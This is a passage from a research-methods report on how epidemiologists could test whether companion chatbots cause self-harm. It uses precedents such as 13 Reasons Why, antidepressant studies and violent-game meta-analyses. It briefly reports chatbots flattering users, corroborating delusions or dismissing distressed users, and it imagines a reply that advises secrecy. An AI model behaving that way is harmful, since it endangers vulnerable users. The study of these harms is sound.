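Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Formal Comment* that both of their methods had allowed for trend and season, whereas Romer's had ignored season. They wrote that Netflix had advertised the series to young people throughout March, which could explain the earlier rise. A boy in the series also attempts suicide, so male viewers had someone to identify with. They added that Romer had confirmed their main finding, the rise among boys in April.

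Romer objected in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that the forecasting method allowed only for a straight-line trend, and that trailers would have had to be as dangerous as the series itself. Twitter discussion of the series took off only in April, and Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April. He later obtained weekly figures, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where he works, reported the result in 2022. Teenage suicides rise in spring and fall in summer, following the school year. After removing this pattern and the longer trend, he found no effect of the series on boys.

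Other researchers found increases with different data. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 studies of the series. One American study, by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, counted 66 extra suicides among males aged 10 to 19 and 37 among females in the three months after the release. The percentage rise was larger for females, which fits the idea of imitation better. However, suicides by the means that the boy in the series used did not increase, which counts against Bridge and colleagues' explanation for the rise among boys. In Ontario, 40 more people under 30 died by suicide than expected, but suicides by the means the main character used did not increase.

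Both sides agree that more boys died in April 2017 than the ordinary trend would predict, but they disagree about whether normal seasonal variation explains the excess. The rise in March is the most serious problem with the theory that the series caused the deaths. Trailers might explain that rise, but only if their effect was remarkably strong. A harmful effect on some girls remains possible, especially because the series may have helped others. In a panel study of the second season by Romer and colleagues, young adults who stopped watching partway through had a higher risk of suicide afterwards, while those who finished had a lower risk. People may have stopped because they already felt worse, but if the series did affect viewers in opposite ways, national totals would show only the net effect on deaths.

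### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Television arrived in some towns before others, but ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so there is no chatbot equivalent of Notel. Most of the events useful as natural experiments are withdrawals. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people were using for companionship. In half of them, the company gave safety, regulation or other firms' rules as a reason.

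Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt their companion had become someone else, and some mourned it and reported worse mental health, according to an earlier study that Do and colleagues cite. The change came from outside pressure rather than from anything users did, so its timing is unlikely to depend on their risk of self-harm. But it tests the effect of a sudden change in a companion's behaviour, and people may have talked to Replika just as much as before.

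Character.AI's restrictions on minors are more promising. The company announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. Because 17-year-olds lost access and 18-year-olds kept it, researchers could compare the change in emergency visits for self-harm at ages 16 and 17 with the change at ages 18 and 19. Young people just above and below the limit have much in common and see the same news. Many 18-year-olds leave school or home, but data from earlier years would show how much difference that normally makes.

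The ban still falls short of the three conditions. It followed a suicide and a series of lawsuits, so parents of younger teenagers may have started watching their children more closely at the same time. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. The ban also has no single starting date, so a girl who deleted the app in October, after the announcement, would count as a user until late November. This is a milder version of Phillips's mistake with the soap operas.

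In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT to which many users had become attached. It restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, then retired it in early 2026. Like the German serial, these changes let researchers check whether an effect repeats. If suicidal thoughts among GPT-4o's users increased after both removals and eased when it returned, coincidence would be a less likely explanation. However, the paying users who regained access may differ from other users in how attached they were.

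The retirement also changed how the chatbot responded to people in danger. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two newer models in 14 emotional situations, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for GPT-5-mini. Recognition of a crisis improved from 8.4 to 9.2, while avoidance of harmful advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis early in the conversation, and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A user who lost GPT-4o may have lost a companion and, on the same day, gained a chatbot that was better at recognising a crisis. A study of self-harm before and after the switch would measure the combined effect of both changes.

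Outages best satisfy the condition that timing is unrelated to risk, because the technical faults that cause them don't depend on how suicidal users are. But most outages last only hours. At the rate estimated earlier for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, about 73 would die by suicide in any six hours, and that number would commonly vary by eight or nine by chance alone. Any plausible effect of a six-hour outage would be too small to detect. Researchers could instead use hourly contacts with crisis lines to see whether people who lose a chatbot for an evening turn to other people, though this would not measure harm that builds up over months.

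Age checks and state laws last longer, and companies or states often introduce them at different times, which makes difference-in-differences possible. An age check that a company introduces in one country before another would be especially useful if researchers knew how many minors it stopped. State laws are less useful because their effects may not be confined to the states that pass them. California and New York now require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but a company may find it easier to change its product nationwide. Teenagers in Texas would then get the same safeguard, and a comparison between the states would show no effect even if the safeguard saved lives. A state that passes such a law may also spend more on school counsellors in the same year, and researchers could mistake the effect of that spending for an effect of the law.

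### What Reddit users wrote afterwards

Do and colleagues tested what happened after 19 of their 30 events, the ones with clear enough dates and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums devoted to the chatbots, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They then used programs to estimate the share of each day's messages that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

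They used an *interrupted time series*, which predicts what would have happened without an event from the level and trend before it. They also included forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes in mood across Reddit. After an average event, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, ranging from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 1% of messages had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 1.11%.

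When an event removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or the ability to talk romantically, the odds of suicidal language rose by 46% more than after other events. Loneliness increased more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations. Some of the effects faded within the two weeks.

This is the best evidence so far that withdrawing a companion can distress people, but the choice of events is seriously flawed. Unless an event ended access altogether, Do and colleagues included it only if there was a record of users reacting badly. Choosing events this way would tend to produce a finding of distress even if most product changes caused little.

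The share of distressed messages can also rise without anyone feeling worse. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 messages a day. Distressed users write 100 of them, and 5% of those mention suicide. Other users write the remaining 900, and 0.5% of those mention it. Overall, 0.95% of messages mention suicide. If the distressed users write twice as many messages after the event, without feeling any worse, the share rises to 1.3%. Do and colleagues analysed whole forums rather than following individuals, so they could not rule this out. They describe their results as changes in what a community writes, not in anyone's clinical condition.

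### Losing a companion and having one

Even a perfect study of a chatbot's withdrawal would measure the effect of losing the chatbot, while the families ask whether using it causes self-harm. People grieve after a divorce whether the marriage was good or bad for them. In the invented figures below, a chatbot increases suicide attempts while people use it, and taking it away temporarily increases them further.

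| Group | Attempts per 100,000 people a month |
|---|---|
| People who never used the chatbot | 100 |
| People still using it | 120 |
| People who lost it this month | 150 |
| People who lost it some months ago | 105 |

A study that ended a month after the withdrawal would show that attempts had risen from 120 to 150. A company could cite this as evidence that its product protects users, even though the product was harming them. Once attempts fell to 105 a month, the reduction would offset the first month's 30 extra attempts within two months. With different figures, attempts could rise because users had lost a companion that kept them safe. Do and colleagues examined only 14 days, which is too short a period to tell these cases apart.

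Researchers can separate the effect of losing a companion from the effect of having one by looking at people who never had one. A ban on minors takes chatbots away from some 16-year-olds, but it also prevents many 13-year-olds from ever starting. If self-harm rose for a few months among the older teenagers and then, over the following years, fell among those who reached 16 under the ban, the most likely explanation would be that having a companion and losing one both increase self-harm. In that case, legislators could keep most of the ban's benefit and avoid some of its harm by closing the product to new users first and giving existing users time to leave.

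### How small a real effect would look

The national rate of teenage suicide would barely change after Character.AI's ban, even if companion chatbots were very dangerous to the people who use them most. Suppose 5% of teenagers are heavy users and heavy use raises their risk of suicide by half. If heavy users would otherwise have had the same risk as everyone else, their use raises the rate for all teenagers by 5% × 50%, or 2.5%.

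Before *13 Reasons Why* was released, about 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month. A 2.5% increase would add about three deaths a month. Chance alone typically moves the monthly number by about 11, the square root of 116, so three more would be hard to notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 18 years of data from before heavy chatbot use began and another 18 from after, with nothing else affecting the rate.

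Self-selection makes the effect on the national rate larger. If heavy users already had three times the risk of other teenagers, they would account for about 14% of suicides even if chatbots were harmless. If chatbots then raised heavy users' risk by half, total suicides would rise by 6.8%.

| | Heavy users start with the same risk | Heavy users start with three times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rate for all teenagers | 2.5% | 6.8% |
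| Extra deaths a month | 3 | 8 |
| Typical random variation in a month | 11 | 11 |
| Years of data needed before and after | 18 | 2.5 |

These are minimum figures, because Bridge and colleagues found that monthly suicides vary more than chance would predict. A flat national suicide rate is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots are safe. The rate was also rising for years before companion chatbots became popular, so a rising rate is equally weak evidence that they are dangerous.

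Running the same arithmetic backwards is a useful check on large claims. If *13 Reasons Why* raised the suicide rate by 29% in April 2017, and a third of young people watched it that month, the risk among viewers must have risen by 87%. If a tenth watched it, their risk must have nearly quadrupled. Anyone who blames chatbots for a large national increase should do the same calculation with the share of young people who are heavy users.

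Most of the random variation comes from teenagers who do not use the product. If researchers could count deaths among heavy users alone, they would expect about 70 a year before heavy use began and 105 a year afterwards, in the example where heavy users start with the same risk as everyone else. The increase is still 35 deaths a year, but researchers could detect it with a little over a year of data on each side instead of 18 years. They would need to know which of the young people who died had been heavy users, and death certificates do not record that.

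## Health records and comparisons within one person

Researchers can also start with people who harmed themselves and find out how they had used chatbots beforehand, rather than starting with users in a panel or trial and waiting for harm. This suits rare outcomes because researchers don't have to follow hundreds of thousands of people who never harm themselves.

### Case-control studies

In a *case-control study*, researchers collect cases, such as teenagers treated for self-harm, and a sample of people without the outcome, called controls. They compare how many in each group had the exposure beforehand. Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer this way (Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues, 2026, *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*).

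Suppose 120 of 400 cases and 60 of 400 controls had used a companion chatbot heavily in the previous month. The odds of heavy use are 120 to 280 among cases and 60 to 340 among controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.4, which is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare.

A one-year trial would need about 168,000 people per group to detect a doubling of suicide deaths. A case-control study could detect the same doubling with about 280 people who died by suicide and 280 controls, if one in ten controls is a heavy chatbot user.

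Choosing the controls is the difficult part. Nascimento and colleagues explain that controls must be people who would have counted as cases if they had had the outcome, and that researchers must choose them without regard to their exposure. If the cases are all the teenagers treated for self-harm at one city's hospitals, the controls should be other teenagers from that city. Controls from a school computer club would probably use chatbots more than most teenagers do, which would make chatbots look safer than they are.

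Researchers can remove confounding by recorded factors, for example by matching each case with a control of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, but they can't match on bullying that nobody recorded. Using chat logs instead of interviews would prevent errors of memory, but not self-selection.

### The day before and a week earlier

A *case-crossover study* compares each person with himself at another time, which avoids much of the self-selection. Malcolm Maclure developed the method in 1991, according to *A protocol for investigation of the effects of outdoor air pollution*. In an early application, researchers compared the hour before a heart attack with earlier hours for the same patient. They estimated that a heart attack was 5.9 times as likely in the hour after vigorous exercise, according to Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2022) in *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover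 design*.

In a hypothetical study, researchers obtain the logs of 200 people treated for self-harm and check whether each person used a chatbot heavily on the day before the injury and on the same weekday a week earlier.

| | Heavy use a week earlier | No heavy use a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use the day before | 10 | 60 |
| No heavy use the day before | 20 | 110 |

The 10 people who used the chatbot heavily on both days and the 110 who did so on neither provide no information about the effect of a change in use. If heavy use made no difference and nothing else had changed during the week, the other 80 would split about evenly between those who used it heavily only on the day before and those who did so only a week earlier. The actual split was 60 to 20, so the odds ratio is 60 / 20, or 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 5.

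Like the panel analyses of changes within each person, this comparison removes confounding by everything that stays the same, even if no one measured it. Using the same weekday also removes differences between school days and weekends.

A general rise in chatbot use can still distort the result. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* compared the day of each suicide with the same weekdays in the rest of that month, including days after the death. It could include those later days because the date of an anniversary doesn't depend on whether the person is alive. Someone who has died can't use a chatbot, so a study of chatbots and suicide can only use earlier days for comparison, when people may have been using chatbots less. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* mentions a remedy, the *case-time-control design*, in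 which researchers also look at the same dates in people who did not have the outcome. If 24 of those people used the chatbot heavily only on the later day and 20 only on the earlier one, the trend alone gives a ratio of 1.2. Dividing the uncorrected odds ratio of 3 by 1.2 would give a corrected odds ratio of 2.5.

The design is also poor at finding slow harm. Morrin and colleagues describe users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Someone who talked to a chatbot for hours every day during that time would be among the 10 people the calculation ignores, even though that use is what his family would complain about. Occasional users are a different problem. Only 42.8% of the young people in RAND's survey who asked chatbots for mental health advice did so at least monthly, according to Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026), so most would have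 no such conversation on either day.

Shahn and colleagues consider the design more reliable for testing whether there is any effect than for measuring its size. One reason is that the calculation assumes the relative effect is the same for everyone. If chatbots endanger only a susceptible subgroup, the estimate of 3 applies neither to that subgroup nor to the average user.

### How a crisis could produce the whole result

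What the design can't remove is confounding by something that changed during the week, and distress changes quickly. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and that:

- one day in ten is a bad day;
- people use the chatbot heavily on 60% of bad days and 10% of other days;
- self-harm is nine times as likely after a bad day as after any other day.

Half of the 200 injuries would then follow a bad day, because bad days are a ninth as common as other days but nine times as dangerous. Of the 100 people who had a bad day, 60 used the chatbot heavily, as did 10 of the other 100, for a total of 70 heavy users on the day before their injury. A week earlier, 20 of the 200 were having a bad day, and 12 of them used the chatbot heavily. So did 18 of the other 180, for a total of 30.

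If use on one day is unrelated to use on the other, about 10 people will appear in both totals, leaving about 60 who used the chatbot heavily only on the day before and 20 who did so only a week earlier. The odds ratio is again 3, although the chatbot harmed nobody.

Researchers who knew which days were bad could compare bad days only with other bad days, and the odds ratio would fall to 1. A chat log gives them some of this information, because the first message of an evening shows how the user felt before the chatbot replied that evening. If he was already desperate when he opened the app, that session did not cause his despair, though it may have made it worse.

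### Months with and without a chatbot

The *self-controlled case series* also uses only people who had the outcome, but it covers a whole period of each person's life instead of looking back from each injury. Researchers compare the rate of injuries while the person was exposed with the rate while unexposed. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* credits the method to Farrington in 1995 and says it became widely known through research on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

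For example, 100 people might each use a companion chatbot for three months of the same year and injure themselves once in that year. If 40 of the injuries occurred in the 300 months of use and 60 in the 900 other months, the monthly rates are 13.3% and 6.7%, a ratio of 2. As in a case-crossover study, fixed differences between people cannot explain the result. Researchers can also adjust for age and season, but they can't remove the effect of a crisis that coincides with the months of use.

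*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella* states that the event must not change the chance of later exposure or end the period of observation. Self-harm easily breaks both conditions. A death ends observation, so the basic method suits non-fatal self-harm better. An injury can also raise or lower later exposure. If a girl first confides in a chatbot the day after she hurts herself, the injury is counted in her unexposed time and the chatbot looks safer. If her parents take her phone away after an injury, her exposed period is cut short just when the harm occurs, and the chatbot looks more dangerous.

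A graph can reveal whether people's health affects when they start an exposure. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* plotted hospital admissions by the number of days before or after vaccination. There were fewer admissions in the 28 days before, probably because people who had just been ill put off the vaccine, so the study analysed those days separately. Chatbot researchers could plot injuries by the number of weeks before or after a person's first emotional conversation with a chatbot. They would expect a peak before that conversation rather than a dip.

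### Suicide attempts before antidepressant treatment

Researchers studying antidepressants have already found this peak. In *Suicide Risk During Antidepressant Treatment*, Simon, Savarino and colleagues (2006) studied the records of 65,103 members of an American health plan who had started treatment for depression, some more than once. Suicide attempts that led to a hospital stay were 2.4 times as likely in the month after the first prescription as in each of the following five months. Without records from before treatment, this would look like evidence that the drugs were dangerous at first.

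Suicide attempts were most frequent in the month before antidepressant treatment began, especially in the final week. The researchers counted 73 serious attempts in the three months before treatment and 76 in the six months after it began, or about 24 a month before and 13 a month after. They concluded that in many cases the attempt had probably led to the treatment. Greg Simon told MDedge, in *Antidepressant study may resolve suicide concerns*, that the risk after treatment began would have looked very high to anyone who ignored the earlier months.

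Some readers then drew the opposite conclusion, that the drugs had prevented attempts. Simon and Savarino tested both interpretations in *Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy* (2007) by adding patients who had started talking therapy. Whether patients got drugs from a family doctor, drugs from a psychiatrist, or therapy, attempts were most common in the month before treatment, next most common in the month after it began, and then declined. Because the pattern also appeared with therapy, which involves no drug, the most likely explanation is that people seek help when they feel worst and usually improve afterwards.

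The choice of comparison period can reverse the result, even in a very large study. Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, followed 538,577 Swedes who started taking a common type of antidepressant. Their rate of suicide attempts and deaths in the first month of treatment was 4.47 times their rate a year before treatment, but 0.62 times their rate in the month just before it. Neither ratio measures the effect of the drug.

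The same thing happens with other treatments. Among patients in Hong Kong who took methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, suicide attempts were 6.55 times as frequent as usual in the 90 days before treatment, according to *Association of risk of suicide attempts with methylphenidate treatment*. Attempts were still about four times as frequent as usual in the first 90 days of treatment and then returned to their usual rate, according to *Risk of Suicide Attempts With Methylphenidate Treatment for ADHD*.

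Antidepressants may still be unsafe for some people. In *Suicide Behavior Before and After the Start with Antidepressants*, patients aged 18 to 24 attempted suicide at a yearly rate of 4.1% while taking the drugs, compared with 2.2% in the six months before treatment. This may be because they took the drugs mainly when they felt worst, but the pooled randomised trials also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young patients on antidepressants. Simon and colleagues accept that a general decline in suicide attempts after treatment begins could hide harm to a vulnerable subgroup.

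### Separating the chatbot from the crisis

Many people who confide in a chatbot are seeking help, so we should expect self-harm to peak shortly before they start confiding in it. A boy may hurt himself on Sunday and tell ChatGPT about it on Monday. He is at high risk of hurting himself again that week, whatever ChatGPT replies.

Researchers could apply Simon and Savarino's solution by comparing users of different chatbots. If self-harm rose and fell similarly around the first emotional conversation on Character.AI and on ChatGPT, the crisis that prompted the conversation would be the more likely explanation. If self-harm declined among users of one chatbot but stayed high among users of the other, researchers would have reason to suspect the second. They should compare how the risk changes rather than how high it is. In Simon and Savarino's study, attempts were nearly four times as common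 among patients who got drugs from a psychiatrist as among those who got them from a family doctor, almost certainly because doctors refer the patients at highest risk to psychiatrists. Companion apps may similarly attract lonelier people. Researchers would also need a group who had turned to a search engine or a helpline, because two equally harmful chatbots would show the same pattern.

Researchers could also compare different replies to similar messages. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two users who write almost the same thing can receive different answers. Suppose both write that nobody would understand them, and the chatbot's reply to one recommends telling a friend, while its reply to the other says it is better to tell no one. If self-harm in the following week is more common after the second kind of reply, a difference in the users' distress is a much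 less likely explanation. But the two conversations must match from the beginning, because the reply depends on everything the user has written and on anything the chatbot has stored from earlier chats. Long conversations are rarely that similar, so this method will work best for short ones.

The third remedy is to add health records to a natural experiment, such as an outage or the replacement of a model, so that researchers can count injuries among the users it affected.

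### What patient records have shown so far

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The search found 126 patients, and two researchers read their notes. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed the patient's mental health in 38 cases. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

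We cannot tell from these numbers how common harm or benefit is, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the increase in such notes to growing awareness among staff, and says the study does not document a causal link. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, still thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His view is reasonable as a precaution, but it relies on how plausible the cases are, because the study had no comparison group.

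*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a later American search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to April 2026. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", and that in 18 of these the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to a chatbot, so counting keywords alone would have greatly overstated the number of cases.

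The Vanderbilt researchers point out that most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a more flattering model, in May 2024. But more than half of the period they searched also fell after that date, and the number of users grew throughout. Their study did not measure self-harm.

Asking every patient gives better information, even in a very small study. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* describes an audit at a Nigerian clinic where staff asked all 28 patients about stress from technology. Twelve reported stress related to AI, and three of them said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Most lawsuits and log studies have focused on chatbots that agree too readily, so researchers should also look for harm from cold replies.

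Nobody appears to have published a study that links people's chat logs to their hospital and death records. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, sorted 119 articles into five categories, and linked-record studies were not one of them.

### Who holds the data

| Data | Who holds it | How researchers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with times | The company and the user | The user can download and share them |
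| Model version, hidden instructions and safeguards at the time | The company | Mostly only if the company agrees |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm | Hospitals, insurers and national registers | Ethics committees can often waive consent |
| Deaths by suicide | State and national registries | Application to the registry |
| Self-harm without treatment | Nobody, unless the person tells someone | Interviews |

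Health records are the easier half of the data to get. An ethics committee let Simon and colleagues use the health plan's records without asking each patient, and the plan matched its membership lists to death certificates every year. Sweden doesn't require consent for studies based on its registers, which Lagerberg and colleagues linked through each resident's personal identification number. A chatbot account has no such number and may have only an email address and a false birthday, so researchers will usually have to ask participants for the details needed to find their medical records.

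Health records of suicide attempts are fairly accurate but incomplete, because they omit people who never sought care. When Simon checked 30 hospital and outpatient records coded as definite suicide attempts, all 30 described an intention to die. Researchers also need death records, because attempts and deaths mostly involve different people. In the 2006 study, men over 50 accounted for ten deaths and three serious attempts, while women aged 30 or younger accounted for three deaths and 28 attempts.

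The simplest way to get living users' logs is with their consent. European Union law also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Hospitals could ask patients, once they are out of immediate danger, to share the past year's conversations. If 40% of patients had used a chatbot and half of those agreed, staff would have to approach 1,000 patients to obtain the 200 logs in the worked example. Patients who blame the chatbot may be more willing to share, which would exaggerate use on the day before the injury. Others may have deleted the conversations that matter most. *Smartphone screen time and suicide risk in daily life* (Jacobucci, Blacutt and colleagues, 2025) used screenshots from 79 people's phones. The same method could capture conversations in every app before anyone deletes them, though it would also capture messages from friends who never agreed to take part.

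Chat logs are harder to obtain after the user has died. The EU's data protection law does not cover the dead, so each member country makes its own rules. In most American states, a company must give an executor the content of a dead person's online messages only if that person had agreed to it or a court orders it. Legislators wrote those laws mainly for email, and it is unclear how they apply to chatbot conversations. Researchers therefore depend largely on relatives who already have the logs and want to share them, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother did. These relatives are not typical of all families who have lost someone to suicide.

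Companies have no general duty to give researchers their users' conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it, or a service that includes it, as one of these. Researchers would still need separate permission to link the data to health records.

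Hospitals can improve their records without waiting for chatbot companies. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, suggests that clinicians ask patients which models they use, for what purpose and how often. If emergency departments asked every young patient these questions, researchers could use the records for a case-control study, comparing patients who had harmed themselves with those who came in for other reasons, such as a broken arm.

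## Combining the studies: publication bias and the dispute over violent-game meta-analyses

Most studies of violent games were too small to be convincing alone, and so are most chatbot trials. A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. Suppose three studies of 40, 100 and 400 people find correlations of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The simple average is 0.15, but the average weighted by number of participants is 0.08.

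Combining studies reduces the influence of chance, but not of errors that the studies share. In the earlier example of 10,000 teenagers, use of a harmless chatbot had a correlation of 0.09 with self-harm because of self-selection. Fifty surveys of 1,000 such teenagers each would together estimate the correlation precisely, at between about 0.08 and 0.10, even though the chatbot does not cause self-harm.

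### How publication bias inflates an average

A meta-analyst can combine only the studies she can find. *Publication bias* is the distortion that arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Journals may reject studies that find no effect, and many researchers never submit them.

Suppose 100 teams each study 100 people, and the true correlation between violent games and aggression is 0.08. With 100 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.197 to be statistically significant, and only about 12 teams will get one that large by chance. Each of those 12 correlations will be at least about two and a half times the true value, and their average will be 0.24. The other 88 will average about 0.06. The result of a meta-analysis then depends on how many of the 88 are published.

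| Non-significant studies published | Studies in the meta-analysis | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 22 | 34 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.17 |
| None | 12 | 0.24 |

If violent games had no effect and journals published only significant results in the expected direction, the average published correlation would be 0.23. Readers of those journals could hardly tell a true correlation of 0.08 from one of zero.

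Real journals are near the bottom of the table. More than 90% of published hypothesis tests in psychology and psychiatry are significant, although the average study has only about a 35% chance of detecting its target effect, according to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*. Some of the extra significant results come from researchers who try several analyses and report the one that worked, which the noise task made easy. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) gives an extreme case, the theory that willpower runs out with use. An uncorrected meta-analysis put the effect at 0.6 standard deviations, but after correction and careful replication it appears to be below 0.1 and may not exist.

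### Anderson's 0.21 and Ferguson's 0.06

The best-known meta-analysis of violent games, Craig Anderson and colleagues' *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), combined experiments, surveys and panel studies from eastern and western countries. In the experiments, the average correlation between playing a violent game and behaving aggressively soon afterwards was 0.21, according to the psychologist Joseph Hilgard's blog, Crystal Prison Zone. Anderson and colleagues saw little evidence of publication bias, and they found larger effects in the studies they considered better. Rowell Huesmann was referring to this paper when he wrote of nailing the coffin shut on doubts.

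Christopher Ferguson and a co-author objected in *Much Ado About Nothing* that other recent meta-analyses, using outcomes closer to serious aggression, had found little evidence of a link. In 2015 Ferguson published his own larger analysis, *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* Most earlier studies had used college students, so he combined 101 studies of children and adolescents. The average correlation between video games and aggression was 0.06. The correlations with depressive symptoms (0.04) and attention problems (0.03) were smaller.

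The two averages measure different things. Anderson's 0.21 describes behaviour in a laboratory minutes after a game, whereas many of the studies of minors used questions about everyday habits and conduct. Critics also objected that Ferguson had calculated his figure from *partial correlations*, which are correlations adjusted for other factors. Suppose the correlation between violent games and aggression is 0.20, and being male correlates with both playing these games (0.40) and aggression (0.30). Adjusting for sex reduces the first correlation to 0.09. A meta-analyst could take either figure from the same study, and partial correlations are hard to compare when studies adjust for different things.

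*Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*, a reanalysis by other researchers, defended using partial correlations where studies had adjusted for similar variables. It estimated correlations of 0.055 for violent games and 0.062 for video games in general. Both estimates are uncertain, but if violent content were responsible for the association, we would expect a clearly stronger one for violent games.

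### Correcting for studies that nobody published

Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeff Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017. They used a *funnel plot*, a graph that plots each study as a dot, with its effect size against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the true effect, so the dots should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies that found little or no effect are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

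Crystal Prison Zone reports that in the experiments on aggressive behaviour, the effects shrank as the samples grew, and a suspicious number of results were only just significant. The experiments that Anderson and colleagues had labelled "best practices" looked worst, because the label had excluded nearly all of the non-significant results. Hilgard therefore suspected that stronger selection had produced the larger effects in the "better" studies. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* points out that the label required a judgement about whether the comparison game was sufficiently non-violent. Someone who knows a study's result could easily, without meaning to, find more fault with the study if the result is disappointing.

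*Trim-and-fill* is the simplest correction. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, finds the centre, then puts the removed studies back along with a mirror image of each. It usually corrects too little. In the bottom row of the table, every published correlation is at least 0.197, so the centre of the studies left after trimming cannot fall below 0.197, although the true value is 0.08. In the simulations that R-bloggers summarises, trim-and-fill's rate of false positives (finding an effect where none existed) approached 100% under publication bias, as did that of an uncorrected meta-analysis.

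*Regression-based correction* draws a line through the funnel, with standard error, a measure of a study's imprecision, on the horizontal axis. Extending the line to a standard error of zero estimates the result of an infinitely large study. If studies with a standard error of 0.20 average 0.35 and those with 0.10 average 0.20, the line reaches 0.05 at zero. Egger's test, commonly used to detect publication bias, checks whether such a line slopes more than chance would explain.

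The method fails when the studies are all about the same size, as in the table, because there is no slope to measure. It can also overcorrect. A small study may find a larger effect because its researchers supervised the participants more closely, and the method would treat that difference as bias. With correlations, the standard error also depends partly on the correlation itself, which complicates the method. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* argues that the method still works under the conditions typical of correlational research in psychology.

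*P-curve* is a method that uses only the significant studies and is based on how small their p-values are. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. When there is no effect, p-values between 0 and 0.05 are equally common, so a fifth of the significant ones are below 0.01. If the true correlation were 0.21 and each experiment had 140 participants, about two-thirds of the significant p-values would be below 0.01. Hilgard found a fairly flat curve in the "best practices" experiments. He took this to mean either that there was no effect or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results were just significant.

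P-curve cannot distinguish well between those explanations, and it needs many studies. With a true correlation of 0.08 and 100 participants per study, about 31% of the significant results would have p-values below 0.01. That is about four of the 12 significant studies in the table, compared with two or three if there were no effect. P-curve can also overestimate the average effect if true effects vary between experiments, because experiments with stronger effects are more likely to produce significant results.

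Hilgard and colleagues put the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour at 0.15 at most and possibly as low as 0.02, depending on the method. The number of participants an experiment needs depends heavily on which estimate is used. The table shows the number needed for 80% power with a one-sided test for an increase in aggression.

| Estimate for the experiments | Correlation | Participants needed |
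|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.21 | 140 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 190 |
| Hilgard's upper estimate | 0.15 | 270 |
| P-curve | 0.08 | 960 |
| Hilgard's lower estimate | 0.02 | 15,500 |

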